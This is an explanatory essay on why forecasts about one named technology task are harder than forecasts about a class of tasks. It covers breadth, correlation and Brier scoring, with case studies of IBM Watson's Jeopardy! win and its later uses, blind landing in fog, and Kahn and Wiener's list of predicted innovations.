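# Forecasting one named technology task and forecasting a class of tasks: why the first is hard and what breadth changes

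## What a forecast about one task claims, and what a forecast about a class claims

Technology forecasting is the practice of stating in advance, usually with a date or a probability, what machines will be able to do. A forecast can be about one achievement or a whole group of them, and the two kinds go wrong in different ways. Suppose that in 2003 someone had asked an expert on question answering, the branch of computer science that tries to get computers to answer questions in ordinary language, when a computer would win at *Jeopardy!*, the American television quiz show. To be right, she would have had to say January 2011, when IBM's Watson system defeated two human champions (Ferrucci, 2013).

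Even a forecaster who knew every question-answering system and its error rate probably could not have predicted that a computer would beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*. She could hardly have known that a large company would look for a contest to win, or that it would choose this one. Beating human champions at *Jeopardy!* is a named task, a specific achievement that a forecast singles out. Answering factual questions in ordinary language is a class of tasks that a forecast covers together, and it includes the quiz show. The breadth of a forecast is the number of distinct tasks that would count towards it.

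### Four conditions for a named task

A forecaster who puts a date on a named task is predicting that the task will become feasible in time, that someone will choose to attempt it, that the effort will last until it succeeds, and that the result will meet the resolution rule (the stated terms for deciding whether the event has happened).

Here, a task is feasible if a well-resourced group that chose to try could do it, whether or not any group does try. A 2016 survey of AI researchers used much the same definition. A task is achieved once someone has done it and publicly shown the result. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM spent four weeks adapting its existing question-answering system to *Jeopardy!*, and that the system then got 13% of a sample of clues right. This shows only that nobody had a ready-made system that could do the task, not whether a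 determined group could have built one by then. The 2011 match gives only a latest possible date for feasibility.

The choice of task was the hardest part for an outsider to predict. IBM Research wanted a challenge with the popular appeal of Deep Blue, its chess computer, and some relevance to its business, and many contests could have met that description. A core team of about 20 researchers had worked on the project for three years by 2010, and Ferrucci counts almost four years of intensive work up to the match. Projects of that length lose their funding or their leader often enough that a forecaster has to allow for it.

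The wording of the resolution rule can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to leave out two kinds of clues that appear on the ordinary show: those that depend on pictures or sound, and those that the host has to explain aloud. One or two games would decide the contest, which Ferrucci and colleagues considered too few to measure how well the system answered questions. A 2003 forecast that "a computer beats champions at *Jeopardy!* on television" would have been a hit in 2011, but a strict judge could have called it a miss if the forecaster had added "under the show's normal rules".

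Technical expertise helps mostly with judging feasibility. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two common ways of forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. One extrapolates from past capabilities and how fast they have changed. The other reasons from first principles, considering factors such as the resources the human brain uses, the training data available in a domain and the cost of getting a system feedback on its attempts. Either kind of evidence helps a forecaster judge what a group could build. Expertise also helps somewhat with judging effort, since an expert can guess how many people a project would need and for how long. Experts have little evidence about whether a company will pick a quiz show over a crossword tournament, except perhaps rumors from colleagues. Someone who knows the game may also be better at wording the resolution rule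 than a computing expert.

The probabilities of the four conditions also multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the task becoming feasible in time, 80% to someone choosing it if it is feasible, 80% to the effort lasting if someone starts, and 80% to the result meeting the rule if the effort succeeds. She is fairly confident at every step, but her forecast for the whole should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

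A forecast of when a task will be feasible needs different handling from a forecast of when someone will achieve it. A task can't be achieved before it is feasible, but it can stay feasible for years before anyone tries it. Anyone who asks experts for dates of feasibility and then marks them against dates of achievement will find the experts too early, even if they were exactly right. Feasibility is hard to check because an untried task leaves no record, so a judge has to decide what some laboratory could have done. Achievement is easier to check because it is a public event, but its date also depends on everybody's decisions about what to work on.

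### "Any", "all" and "share"

A forecast about a class can take three forms. An "any" forecast is that people will achieve at least one task in the class by some date. An "all" forecast is that they will achieve every task by then. A "share" forecast gives the fraction of tasks they will achieve by then.

The form of the forecast changes what the forecaster has to know. For "any", only one task has to pass all four conditions. If IBM had turned *Jeopardy!* down, some other contest of general knowledge might have satisfied the forecast. For "all", someone has to take up every task, including the ones that are dull, expensive or of no commercial use, and a single neglected task can keep the forecast from coming true. An "all" forecast about feasibility avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to take up the task. A "share" forecast falls between the two, and a few unusual cases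 either way have little effect on it. In each form the forecaster has to fix the list, or at least a clear boundary, beforehand, because after 2011 anyone could define a class to include quiz shows.

A worked example with twenty tasks shows how large the differences are. Each task has a constant 4% yearly rate of being achieved, and the tasks are independent, so news about one doesn't help predict another. The rates for real tasks rise as methods improve, and some tasks are much harder than others. But holding everything else equal means that any difference between the forecasts comes from breadth.

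At a constant rate of 4% a year, the chance that a task is still undone after *t* years is e^(−0.04*t*). After five years that is 0.82, so there is an 18% chance that someone has achieved it. An "any" forecast fails only if all twenty tasks are still undone, which has a chance of 0.82^20, or about 0.018. An "all" forecast reaches an even chance when each task has about a 96.6% chance of being done, because 0.966^20 is about one half. That takes about 84 years.

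| Forecast | Chance within five years | Median wait | Range holding the middle 80% of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named task | 18% | 17 years | 2.6 to 58 years |
| "Any" of the twenty | 98% | 0.9 years | 0.1 to 2.9 years |
| "All" twenty | about 1 in 680 trillion | 84 years | 55 to 131 years |

The row for the named task shows why predicted dates for single achievements look so poor in hindsight. Even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly, which no real forecaster does, would have to give a range from under three years to nearly sixty.

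The range in the "any" row is proportionally as wide as the range for one task, with the upper end about 22 times the lower end in both. The "any" row looks more impressive only because breadth makes everything happen twenty times sooner, which cuts the typical wait to less than a year, much shorter than the five years allowed. The "any" forecaster is no better than the one-task forecaster at predicting the month of the first achievement.

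"All" has the narrowest range in proportion, but it depends heavily on the hardest task. If one of the twenty tasks has a rate of 0.5% a year instead of 4%, the median wait for "all" rises from 84 years to about 149, while the median wait for "any" stays at 0.9. Forecasters need to know the easy end of the class to predict "any" and the hard end to predict "all". One slow task in twenty can change the share by at most five percentage points.

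### Separate accidents and common causes

The expected share after five years is 18%, the same as the chance for one task. Breadth might bring the actual share closer to that figure.

Give each task a 1 if someone has achieved it by the end of the period and a 0 if nobody has. Call the chance of a 1 *p*, and the number of tasks *n*. The variance of a single result, the usual measure of its spread, is *p*(1 − *p*). Now let *r* be the correlation between any two tasks: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always come out the same way. The variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*) from the tasks taken singly, plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) from all the pairs. The share is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by *n*²:

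variance of the share = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009) give this formula in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* for yes-or-no results that come in clusters, such as repeated observations of one subject. The same formula applies to tasks if every task has the same *p* and every pair of tasks has the same *r*.

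The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss. For one task in the example it is 39 percentage points, which is large because the result can only be 0 or 100%. For the share of twenty independent tasks it is 9 points. If *r* is 0.3 it is 22 points, so nearly half of the gain from breadth is lost. With two hundred tasks the standard deviation falls to 3 points if they are independent, but only to 21 if *r* is 0.3. It then stays at about 21 however many more tasks the forecaster adds, because the variance approaches *rp*(1 − *p*), which does not depend on *n*.

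Correlation of this sort comes from causes that speed or slow many tasks at once, such as a new general method or a cut in funding across a field. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a general method arrives at the start of the period. Each task has a 60% chance of being achieved within five years if the method arrives, and a 7.6% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 18%, and the correlation between tasks is about 0.3. Out of twenty tasks, the forecaster should now expect either about twelve achievements or only one or two, and the overall average of 3.6 is far from both. Out of two thousand, she should expect about 1,200 or about 150. On a long list, separate accidents roughly balance, such as a team leader resigning or a dispute over rules spoiling one result, but whether the method will arrive is as uncertain as it was for one task.

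Misjudging the general pace has the same effect. If the true rate is 8% a year and the forecaster believes it is 4%, she will predict a share of 18% after five years when the expected share is 33%, and every forecast on her list will be too low.

Common causes bring the chances of "any" and "all" closer together. In the example with the general method, the five-year chance of "any" drops from 98% to about 84%, because a period without the method may well produce no successes. The chance of "all" rises from 1 in 680 trillion to about 1 in 137,000, which is still tiny. These figures depend on more than *r*. Faes and colleagues mention the beta-binomial model as a way to estimate such correlations. In that model, the chance that the tasks share can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas the example allowed only two values. With the same average and correlation, the model gives "any" a chance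 of about 66%. The spread of the share is the same under both models, so a "share" forecaster needs only *p* and *r*, while an "any" forecaster must also estimate how low the tasks' shared chance would be in a bad period.

The loss of information from correlation can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For *n* tasks with correlation *r*, it is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Twenty tasks with a correlation of 0.3 count as about three independent tasks. Faes and colleagues show that at a correlation of 0.5, a group of observations never counts as more than two, however large it grows. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a guide to survey statistics, gives an example in which 250 people from a handful of sites provide as much information as about 44 independent people, because people at the same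 site resemble each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for sources of advice whose errors are correlated, which together are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources.

The pattern of correlation across the class matters as well as its size. The figures above assume that every pair of tasks is equally correlated. Faes and colleagues also consider a pattern in which correlation fades with distance, as it does between measurements further apart in time. If the twenty tasks are ordered so that neighbours have a correlation of 0.3, tasks two places apart 0.09, and so on, they count as about eleven tasks instead of three. Twenty tasks that rely on different methods, data and sponsors therefore give a forecaster much more information than twenty variations on a quiz.

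Forecasts of feasibility may well gain less from covering many tasks than forecasts of achievement do. A new method can make many tasks feasible at once, so the dates when they become feasible should be closely correlated. Achievement also depends on who takes up which task, which is more haphazard. IBM's choice of a quiz show, for example, had little bearing on whether another firm would try crosswords. Such choices make any single achievement harder to date, but the errors they cause cancel out over a long list of tasks.

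### Marking the forecasts

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance will happen. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated, because if she gives one named task an 18% chance, neither success nor failure does much to prove her right or wrong.

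A list of twenty such forecasts is a better test, though shared causes weaken it too. Suppose the forecaster expected people to achieve 18% of the tasks within five years, and they achieve eight of the twenty, or 40%. If the outcomes are independent, she has missed by about two and a half standard deviations, and her rates were probably wrong. If the correlation *r* between outcomes is 0.3, she has missed by about one standard deviation, which often happens even when the rates are right.

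The usual mark for a set of probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. For two forecasts:

- 80% on a task that someone achieves: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% on a task that nobody achieves: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average of the two, 0.065. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts. Brier's version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures here.

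Brier's example shows why calibration is not enough. He took ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but could not have told a wet day from a dry one. Halved to fit the version of the score used here, her score would have been 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095 (lower is better). Brier concluded that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally close to 0% or 100%.

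He also wanted a score that nobody could improve by misstating their opinion, and this one qualifies. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Stating the true chance makes the second term zero, but she can reduce the first only by learning something that moves the chance itself towards 0 or 1.

That first term makes it risky to compare scores between narrow and broad forecasts. In the twenty-task example, a forecaster who knows the rates perfectly can expect different scores with the same knowledge: 0.15 on one named task, 0.018 on "any" of the twenty, and practically zero on "all" within five years, for saying that it won't happen. A fair comparison scores different forecasters on the same questions, or compares each score with that of a simple rule, such as always stating the past frequency, on those questions.

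### What breadth costs

Adding tasks to an "any" forecast nearly always makes it more certain, but the forecaster can't name the task that will be first. In the example, the chance that at least one of the twenty tasks is done is 98%, but at equal rates each has a 5% chance of being first. The expert of 2003 might reasonably have predicted, correctly, that within ten years a computer would beat strong human players at some well-known contest of general knowledge. A research director deciding whether to fund work on question answering could have used that forecast. It would have been less useful to the producers of *Jeopardy!* if they wanted to know whether a computer would compete on their show. Even if *Jeopardy!* had been one of the twenty tasks, the chance of a computer succeeding at it within five years would still have been 18%.

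## Watson and Jeopardy: a task few would have thought to name

According to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, Charles Lickel, a research manager at IBM, was having dinner with coworkers in 2004 when nearly everyone else in the restaurant left their meals to watch Ken Jennings on *Jeopardy!* Jennings was in the middle of a run of 74 straight wins. Lickel suggested that IBM build a computer that could play the game.

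IBM was looking for a successor to Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ferrucci, who later led the project, recalls in the AI Podcast's *David Ferrucci* that executives were pitching the idea of a machine that could play Jeopardy in 2004 and 2005, and that senior people in the field told them it was crazy. The idea came up again at the end of 2006, when he was finishing other projects and had more time. He argued that a machine could do it, and he says that by then the executives just wanted somebody crazy enough to agree.

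IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives a shorter version of the story, in which Ferrucci pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006. The longer version is more useful to a forecaster because it includes the roughly two years when the idea had a well-funded sponsor but nobody willing to lead the work. So even someone who had heard about the idea in 2004 had no strong reason to expect a match.

### What an expert could have known

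Ferrucci's team was already working on open-domain factoid question answering, which means giving short factual answers to questions on any subject. Experts in the field could consult public results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government evaluation that gave systems a week to answer 500 questions. IBM's system, PIQUANT, was among the top three to five, and Ferrucci and colleagues put its accuracy there at around 33%. Thompson (2010), in *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?*, reports accuracy of about 70% for the best systems in government competitions, on questions as simple as "What is the capital of Russia?"

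An expert could also have seen reasons to expect progress. Thompson describes how, in the early 2000s, computing became much cheaper and the amount of text online grew rapidly. Researchers could now use statistics to learn which words go together, instead of typing in facts by hand. But companies had passed over question answering before. Hardesty (2011), in *The Brains Behind Watson*, recalls that START, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system, went online in 1993, and that search engines then took over because they were much easier to build, although their answers were less precise.

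An expert in 2004 could probably have predicted that a large team with a lot of hardware would do much better than PIQUANT, which four people had built. To predict that the task would be a quiz show, she would also have needed to know that a contestant's winning streak had caught a manager's attention, and to have some idea of how the producers would react. Harry Friedman, the show's executive producer, told Thompson that nobody had ever suggested anything like it, and that he took the proposal seriously because of IBM's earlier chess match. A university group with the same software might never have got on the air.

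### The distance to a champion

Ferrucci and colleagues used two numbers to compare machines with contestants. Percent answered is the proportion of clues a player attempts, and precision is the proportion of those attempts that are right. A machine can raise its precision by attempting only the clues it is most confident about, provided it tends to be right more often when it is more confident. Suppose a system would get 40% of clues right if it attempted them all. If it could tell perfectly which of its answers were right, it could attempt half the clues and get 80% of those right, but if it couldn't tell at all, its precision would stay at 40% however few it attempted.

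Wrong answers cost money on *Jeopardy!*, so a contestant needs to know when to stay silent. The team analyzed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues and were right on 85 to 95% of those. Jennings answered 62% in his winning games and was right on 92% of those. The winners probably knew more answers than these figures show, because the figures leave out clues on which an opponent buzzed first. The team estimated that a machine would have to attempt about 70% of clues and get more than 80% of those right, taking three seconds or less on each.

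PIQUANT performed far below any Jeopardy winner. It got 13% of clues right in a test that Ferrucci and colleagues date to December 2006. Its confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right, as its precision was only 47% on the 5% of clues it was surest about. Thompson reports that it was right only 15% of the time when it was confident enough to answer. That doesn't fit the published results, but it would still put PIQUANT far below any winner. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored under 15%.

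The range of subjects made it impractical to prepare tables of facts. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team counted 2,500 kinds of answer, such as a country or a chess maneuver, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Even the later system could answer fewer than 2% of clues by simply looking up the answer in a database. The team spent many months programming methods from published research, with little effect, before settling on a new design, DeepQA, in the last quarter of 2007.

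DeepQA first analyzes the clue in several ways at once, partly to work out what kind of thing the answer should be. It then runs many searches over its stored text and extracts several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer is among the top 250 candidates. If the right answer is missing, Watson cannot answer correctly. Quick tests then cut the list to about a hundred.

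The remaining candidates go through a slower check. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson searches again with the candidate "Nixon" added, and finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs rate the evidence for each candidate. A program that counts matching words gives "Ford" about the same score as "Nixon", since both names are in the sentence. Another compares the grammar and scores "Nixon" higher, because the clue is about the person who was pardoned. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers then combines the scores into a confidence for each candidate. Watson uses the confidence in its best answer, along with the state of the game, to decide whether to buzz.

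No single method dominated, and most of the improvement came from adding and testing many small components. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years. After some early jumps, its results on past clues improved fairly steadily:

| Date | System | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | PIQUANT | 13% on all clues, 47% on the surest 5% |
| Mid-2008 | DeepQA | over 50% on all clues |
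| End of 2008 | DeepQA | about 70% when attempting 70% of clues |
| 2010 | DeepQA | about 85% when attempting 70% of clues |

Speed was a separate problem. At the end of 2008 a single processor took two hours to answer one clue. The team could check candidate answers at the same time, so it spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues also built a simulation of the game and used it to work out when Watson should buzz, which clue it should pick and how much it should wager (*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, 2014). In the televised match Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the other champion.

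### Forecasts from inside the project

At the end of 2006 Ferrucci's group did a feasibility study and concluded that a machine could reach the goal in three to five years. The work took about four. Their estimate was much narrower than the one in the earlier example of a single task with a known rate, where the forecaster had to give a range from under three years to nearly sixty.

Ferrucci's group could be more precise because it was forecasting its own project. IBM had chosen the task, and in 2007, according to Thompson, Ferrucci's bosses gave him three to five years and a team of 15. So the group mainly had to judge whether the machine was feasible, using a baseline score and a target taken from past games. Later it also tested the system regularly on unseen clues. At the end of 2008, two years before the match, DeepQA was about ten points short of the required precision. Someone who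 had seen those scores and knew that IBM would keep funding the project could have made a good guess at the date, but outsiders had neither piece of information.

The show's schedule helped too. Baker writes in *The programmer's dilemma* that Friedman had to see a viable machine by 2009 before he would approve a match for late 2010 or early 2011. The deadline led Ferrucci to rely on existing technology instead of waiting for a new kind of computer.

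However, one successful forecast is weak evidence that the group was good at forecasting. A team that has promised results in three to five years will push to meet that deadline and can drop whatever is not essential. Ferrucci says that he got lucky. If IBM had canceled the project in its third year, few people would remember the study.

Ferrucci writes that IBM's technical staff still had doubts after senior executives had approved the project. In the AI Podcast interview, he recalls that a researcher who had long worked with him on question answering thought they would need "Maxwell's equations for question answering". Maxwell's equations are the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, so this meant a fundamental theory that nobody had. Ferrucci assumed that existing methods would be enough if the team combined them well, and he admits that the project would have failed if his colleague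 had been right. The disagreement couldn't be settled from the 2006 baseline, but the 2008 scores went a long way towards settling it.

The task also changed over time. When one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date, the team found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues more playful. Anyone who had judged Watson's progress on older games would have been too optimistic.

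In 2010 Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants, who were weaker on the whole than Jennings and Rutter. Thompson saw it win four of six games on one day and lose four of seven on another. A forecaster who knew all this could have been nearly certain that Watson would be competitive, but not very confident that it would win one short match against the two best players.

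### Whether experts would have missed it

Thompson writes that nobody had tackled *Jeopardy!* because experts assumed it was too hard. Ferrucci told him that people's reaction was "No, it's too hard, forget it, no way can you do it." These accounts all date from after IBM started the project, and most come from Ferrucci, whose achievement looks greater the more people had doubted it. They are recollections of what people thought, without the dates and probabilities needed to score them as forecasts.

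Turning down the project is also different from predicting that it would fail. A scientist who gave it a 30% chance of success might reasonably have refused to spend years on it. Ferrucci says people refused because they didn't want to risk their reputations and careers.

Still, if the recollections are roughly right, IBM's unpredictable choice of task doesn't fully explain the missed forecast. IBM's executives had already named *Jeopardy!* when they asked scientists for their opinions. The scientists only had to judge whether a machine could win, a question within their own field, and many were too pessimistic. Outsiders probably wouldn't have thought of the task, but some experts who had considered it would still have given the wrong answer.

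People disagreed even after the match about whether Watson could have been built earlier. Aaronson (2011), a computer scientist, asked on his blog the day after the last broadcast whether something like it could have been built in 2000. One reader said that the hardware ruled it out, because Watson's computers could reportedly perform 80 trillion operations a second and the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 managed 4.9 trillion. Another couldn't see why Watson needed so much computing power, and thought that the main thing missing ten years earlier was Wikipedia. A third claimed to have had the idea of a *Jeopardy!* computer in the early 1990s and to have built one for a narrower range of subjects. He offered no evidence, and his claim can't count as a forecast because he made it after the match.

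Aaronson then asked his readers to name the next task. He wanted something one step less formal than *Jeopardy!* that IBM could use for a publicity stunt in 2025, and he ruled out anything that amounted to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. *A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) reports that IBM put a computer up against a champion debater in 2019, in a televised debate on whether to subsidize preschools. Guessing in 2011 that the contest would be a debate would have been much harder than guessing that IBM would want another contest, which was fairly easy.

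### A narrow forecast and a broad one

A forecaster in 2004 could have predicted that a computer would beat champions at *Jeopardy!* by 2011, or that a computer would match people at some public test of factual knowledge by 2015.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a well-funded team could build a champion quiz machine by early 2011. If it is feasible, she gives each contest a 2% chance that somebody will take it up, stay with it and win under the rules. Her forecast for *Jeopardy!* should then be 1%. If a win in any of twenty similar contests would count, and people decide about each one independently, her forecast rises to about 17%, and with a hundred contests to about 43%. It can never pass 50%, because all the contests depend on the same technology. The later date in the broad forecast would raise that limit by giving the technology more time.

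A 1% forecast for *Jeopardy!* would have been sensible in 2004, but its Brier score would have been 0.98, almost the worst possible.

The wording of both forecasts could cause trouble. IBM held the deciding game on January 14, 2011, and the show aired in February. If "by 2011" means before the year begins, the narrow forecast missed by two weeks. The broad forecast has a worse problem, because it doesn't define which people the computer has to match or what counts as a test. TREC was a public test of factual knowledge, and a person answering from memory might well have scored below the best systems of 2004. A lenient judge could therefore have called the forecast true on the day it was made. The forecaster could fix this by requiring an existing contest for human players, with opponents who have won it before. The forecast would then cover fewer events, but people could agree on whether it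 had come true.

With that wording, both forecasts came true through the same match, so it remains unclear whether the broad one would have succeeded without IBM. Ferrucci told Thompson he thought a rival might do it if he didn't, and there were other contests to choose from. One of Aaronson's readers recommended a format in which each question is a series of clues and players can interrupt at any point. By 2026 the technology was common, and *Jeopardy!* had become a solved benchmark according to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), which tests a single free model running on a local computer. But such models arrived well after 2015, and they learn general language skills from huge amounts of text, whereas Watson relied on machinery built for the task. If IBM had said no, a forecaster with a 2015 deadline would have needed another sponsor to pay for a large project.

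### From one success to a class of uses

After the match, many people made the opposite mistake and expected too much from one achievement. Ford (2011), in *Will IBM’s Watson put your job in jeopardy?*, quotes an IBM executive who said the technology "will revolutionize industries at a level which has never been done before." Ford thought customer service, legal research and medical diagnosis were obvious applications. He knew that Watson was highly specialized but pointed out that most jobs are too, so companies could adapt the technology to one job after another. That would work if the jobs needed roughly the skills Watson already had.

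IBM had tested whether the design would transfer to one task close to *Jeopardy!*. In mid-2008, Ferrucci and colleagues tried DeepQA on TREC questions. It got about 35% right, compared with over 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues, even though the TREC questions were simpler. In a few weeks they added parts from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra and retrained the system on TREC questions, and its accuracy rose above 60%. Neither PIQUANT nor OpenEphyra had reached 50%. The design did transfer to another set of factual questions, but only after extra work, and this was about as favorable a test as the team could have chosen.

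Medicine was further from *Jeopardy!*, because doctors often have to seek out the kind of information that a quiz clue already contains. The team ran the *Jeopardy!* system unchanged on 188 diagnosis questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz of the American College of Physicians. In slides from 2010, the team described this as a beginning and gave no score. It also listed what a doctor's assistant would need beyond quiz answers, including the ability to work from a patient's entire medical record and to hold a dialogue. Ferrucci later described a planned machine that would offer five possible diagnoses and explain what further information would make it more confident.

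IBM found medical customers within months. Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* reports that the health insurer WellPoint hired Watson in September 2011 to help doctors diagnose patients and suggest treatments. Medical students at Columbia University were training it to answer doctors' questions, according to Society for Science's *Watson a game-changer for science*. One of Aaronson's readers had already written "I doubt it" on February 18, 2011, after hearing of a medical agreement.

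He seems to have been closer to the truth than the executive. An Aventine podcast with the AI critic Gary Marcus describes Watson's story as one that "went terribly wrong", though that verdict is about Watson in general. IBM's own history claims that about 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson, and lists work on weather forecasts and satellite images. It doesn't list medicine, which hints at how the medical projects ended but doesn't establish it. Some of the products it does list may share little with the quiz machine except the name. Analyzing a satellite image, for example, is a different task from finding an answer in a text.

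The record for tutoring is clearer. Toppo reports that Satya Nitta, a researcher at IBM, persuaded the company to spend more than $100 million on a tutor that could teach any child with a laptop. The project brought together 130 technologists. Sesame Workshop, a partner, imagined a talking Elmo doll that would assess children's skills, and the publisher Pearson promised that college students would soon be able to talk with Watson in real time. Nitta had been more cautious about dates and told his bosses that the tutor would take 25 years.

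In trials, the system asked students to write answers in their own words. Some typed "IDK", and others gave shorter and shorter replies. The tutor had little or no visible effect on learning, and by 2017 the project was essentially dead. Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on Pearson's side, recalled that Watson failed whenever students asked something unexpected. Better factual answers might have helped there, but Nitta thought the main problem was that Watson couldn't keep students interested, and nothing in *Jeopardy!* had tested that. In 2024 he still didn't accept that newer chatbots were tutors, though he allowed that they might be good homework helpers. He said several years of independent research showing a real difference on a large scale would change his mind.

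## Inventions forecast by purpose and by kind: Gilfillan, Kahn and Wiener, and Japan's Delphi surveys

The idea that a broad forecast is safer than a narrow one is much older than Watson. In the 1930s S. Colum Gilfillan, an American sociologist, argued that when many inventions compete to meet a need, it is easier to predict that one of them will succeed than to predict which. In his example, a forecaster could expect that pilots would be able to fly in fog without knowing what device they would use.

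Gilfillan's theory of invention supported this. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) describes how Gilfillan wrote a history of the ship as a case study and concluded that important inventions grow by small additions, some too small to notice. He rejected the idea of a heroic inventor who creates something from nothing. If many people are making small improvements to similar designs, one inventor's failure delays the result only a little. A forecast that the need will be met can therefore ignore such failures, unlike a forecast about one inventor's design.

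### Landing in fog

Pilots in the 1930s had many designs for blind-landing systems to choose from. TIME's *Transport* quotes Irving Metcalf, a US Bureau of Air Commerce engineer who had designed one himself, joking that you couldn't throw away a whiskey bottle without "hitting somebody who's just invented a blind-landing system." *Fortune* counted about ten dependable systems. Science News' *Patent Claims Television Can Land Plane in Fog* (1936) reports a patent on using television to land planes in fog. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* also mentions many schemes for clearing fog from runways.

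Radar, still in early development in the mid-1930s, became one of the methods pilots relied on. In Ground Control Approach, a controller follows the plane on radar and tells the pilot by radio how to correct his course. Gilfillan Brothers, a Los Angeles company that happened to share the forecaster's name, was hired in 1942 to produce the first such system and had one by the following year. According to the hobby blog Progress Is Fine (2017), the system later helped planes land at a rate of one a minute during the Berlin Airlift.

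Someone who had bet in 1936 on television as the way to land aircraft in fog would have lost. A bet that some reliable way would be found would have won, even if nobody had listed radar. A forecaster who defines a class by a need, instead of listing ten systems, includes methods she has never heard of.

A bet that the need would be met still requires careful wording, as the broad quiz forecast did, because *Fortune*'s ten dependable systems might already have met that need. Flying in fog also posed more than one difficulty. *Flying Blind* describes it as extremely dangerous even far from an airport, and landing was harder because misjudging the runway by a few feet could be disastrous. A forecaster would have had to specify which difficulty she meant and how routinely pilots had to overcome it, for example on scheduled passenger flights.

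### When all the rivals fail

Gilfillan's argument concerns an "any" forecast, so it is weaker if the rival methods share an obstacle. A radio beam and a television picture, for example, both depend on a clean signal. If bad signals had been the main obstacle, ten more radio systems would have added little to the forecaster's confidence, and one promising way of clearing the fog would have added more.

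The forecast also fails if the need has no workable solution. Inventors have proposed many perpetual motion machines, and the number of proposals has never made one more likely to work. Having many rival proposals can even be a bad sign, since a problem that somebody had solved well would attract fewer.

A problem may be solvable and still attract no funding. Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a committee of the US Congress, complained that fundamental civilian inventions got no effective support. They took so long to develop that the early inventors' 17-year patents expired before they could earn much. His examples were the helicopter, television, a voice-operated typewriter and a machine for reading print. The last two are needs in the sense of his earlier argument, because any mechanism that performed the task would meet them.

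He also listed a newspaper that a radio receiver would print at home, which specifies the method. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) ranks Gilfillan and his colleague William Ogburn among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically. Ogburn had doubted in 1947 that many people would buy this machine. In a passage reprinted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he pointed out that people could already get a cheap newspaper by mail or messenger. Farmers might want the machine because their papers came late, but only those with electricity could use it. People did eventually get their news at home electronically, on screens, so it would have been better to forecast the need than the machine.

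### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Single examples, such as a need that inventors met or a machine that nobody bought, can't show how often forecasts of either kind come true. Measuring that requires scoring a long list made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

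Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all hundred forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true in time. According to a summary published by Nokia, more than 55 to 60% had not occurred by 2000. Albright then sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, so the other fields together must have had a lower success rate than the list as a whole.

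Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities. If "very likely" meant 80%, and 45 of their hundred forecasts came true, their Brier score would be 0.37, worse than if they had assigned 50% to every forecast. Their forecasts for computers and communications would have scored 0.16. Overall, they would have had 35 fewer successes than the 80 expected. If the outcomes were independent, that shortfall would be almost nine standard deviations, which would leave little doubt that they were overconfident. But with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes, it would be only about 1.6 standard deviations, and a general slowdown outside computing could explain much of the shortfall.

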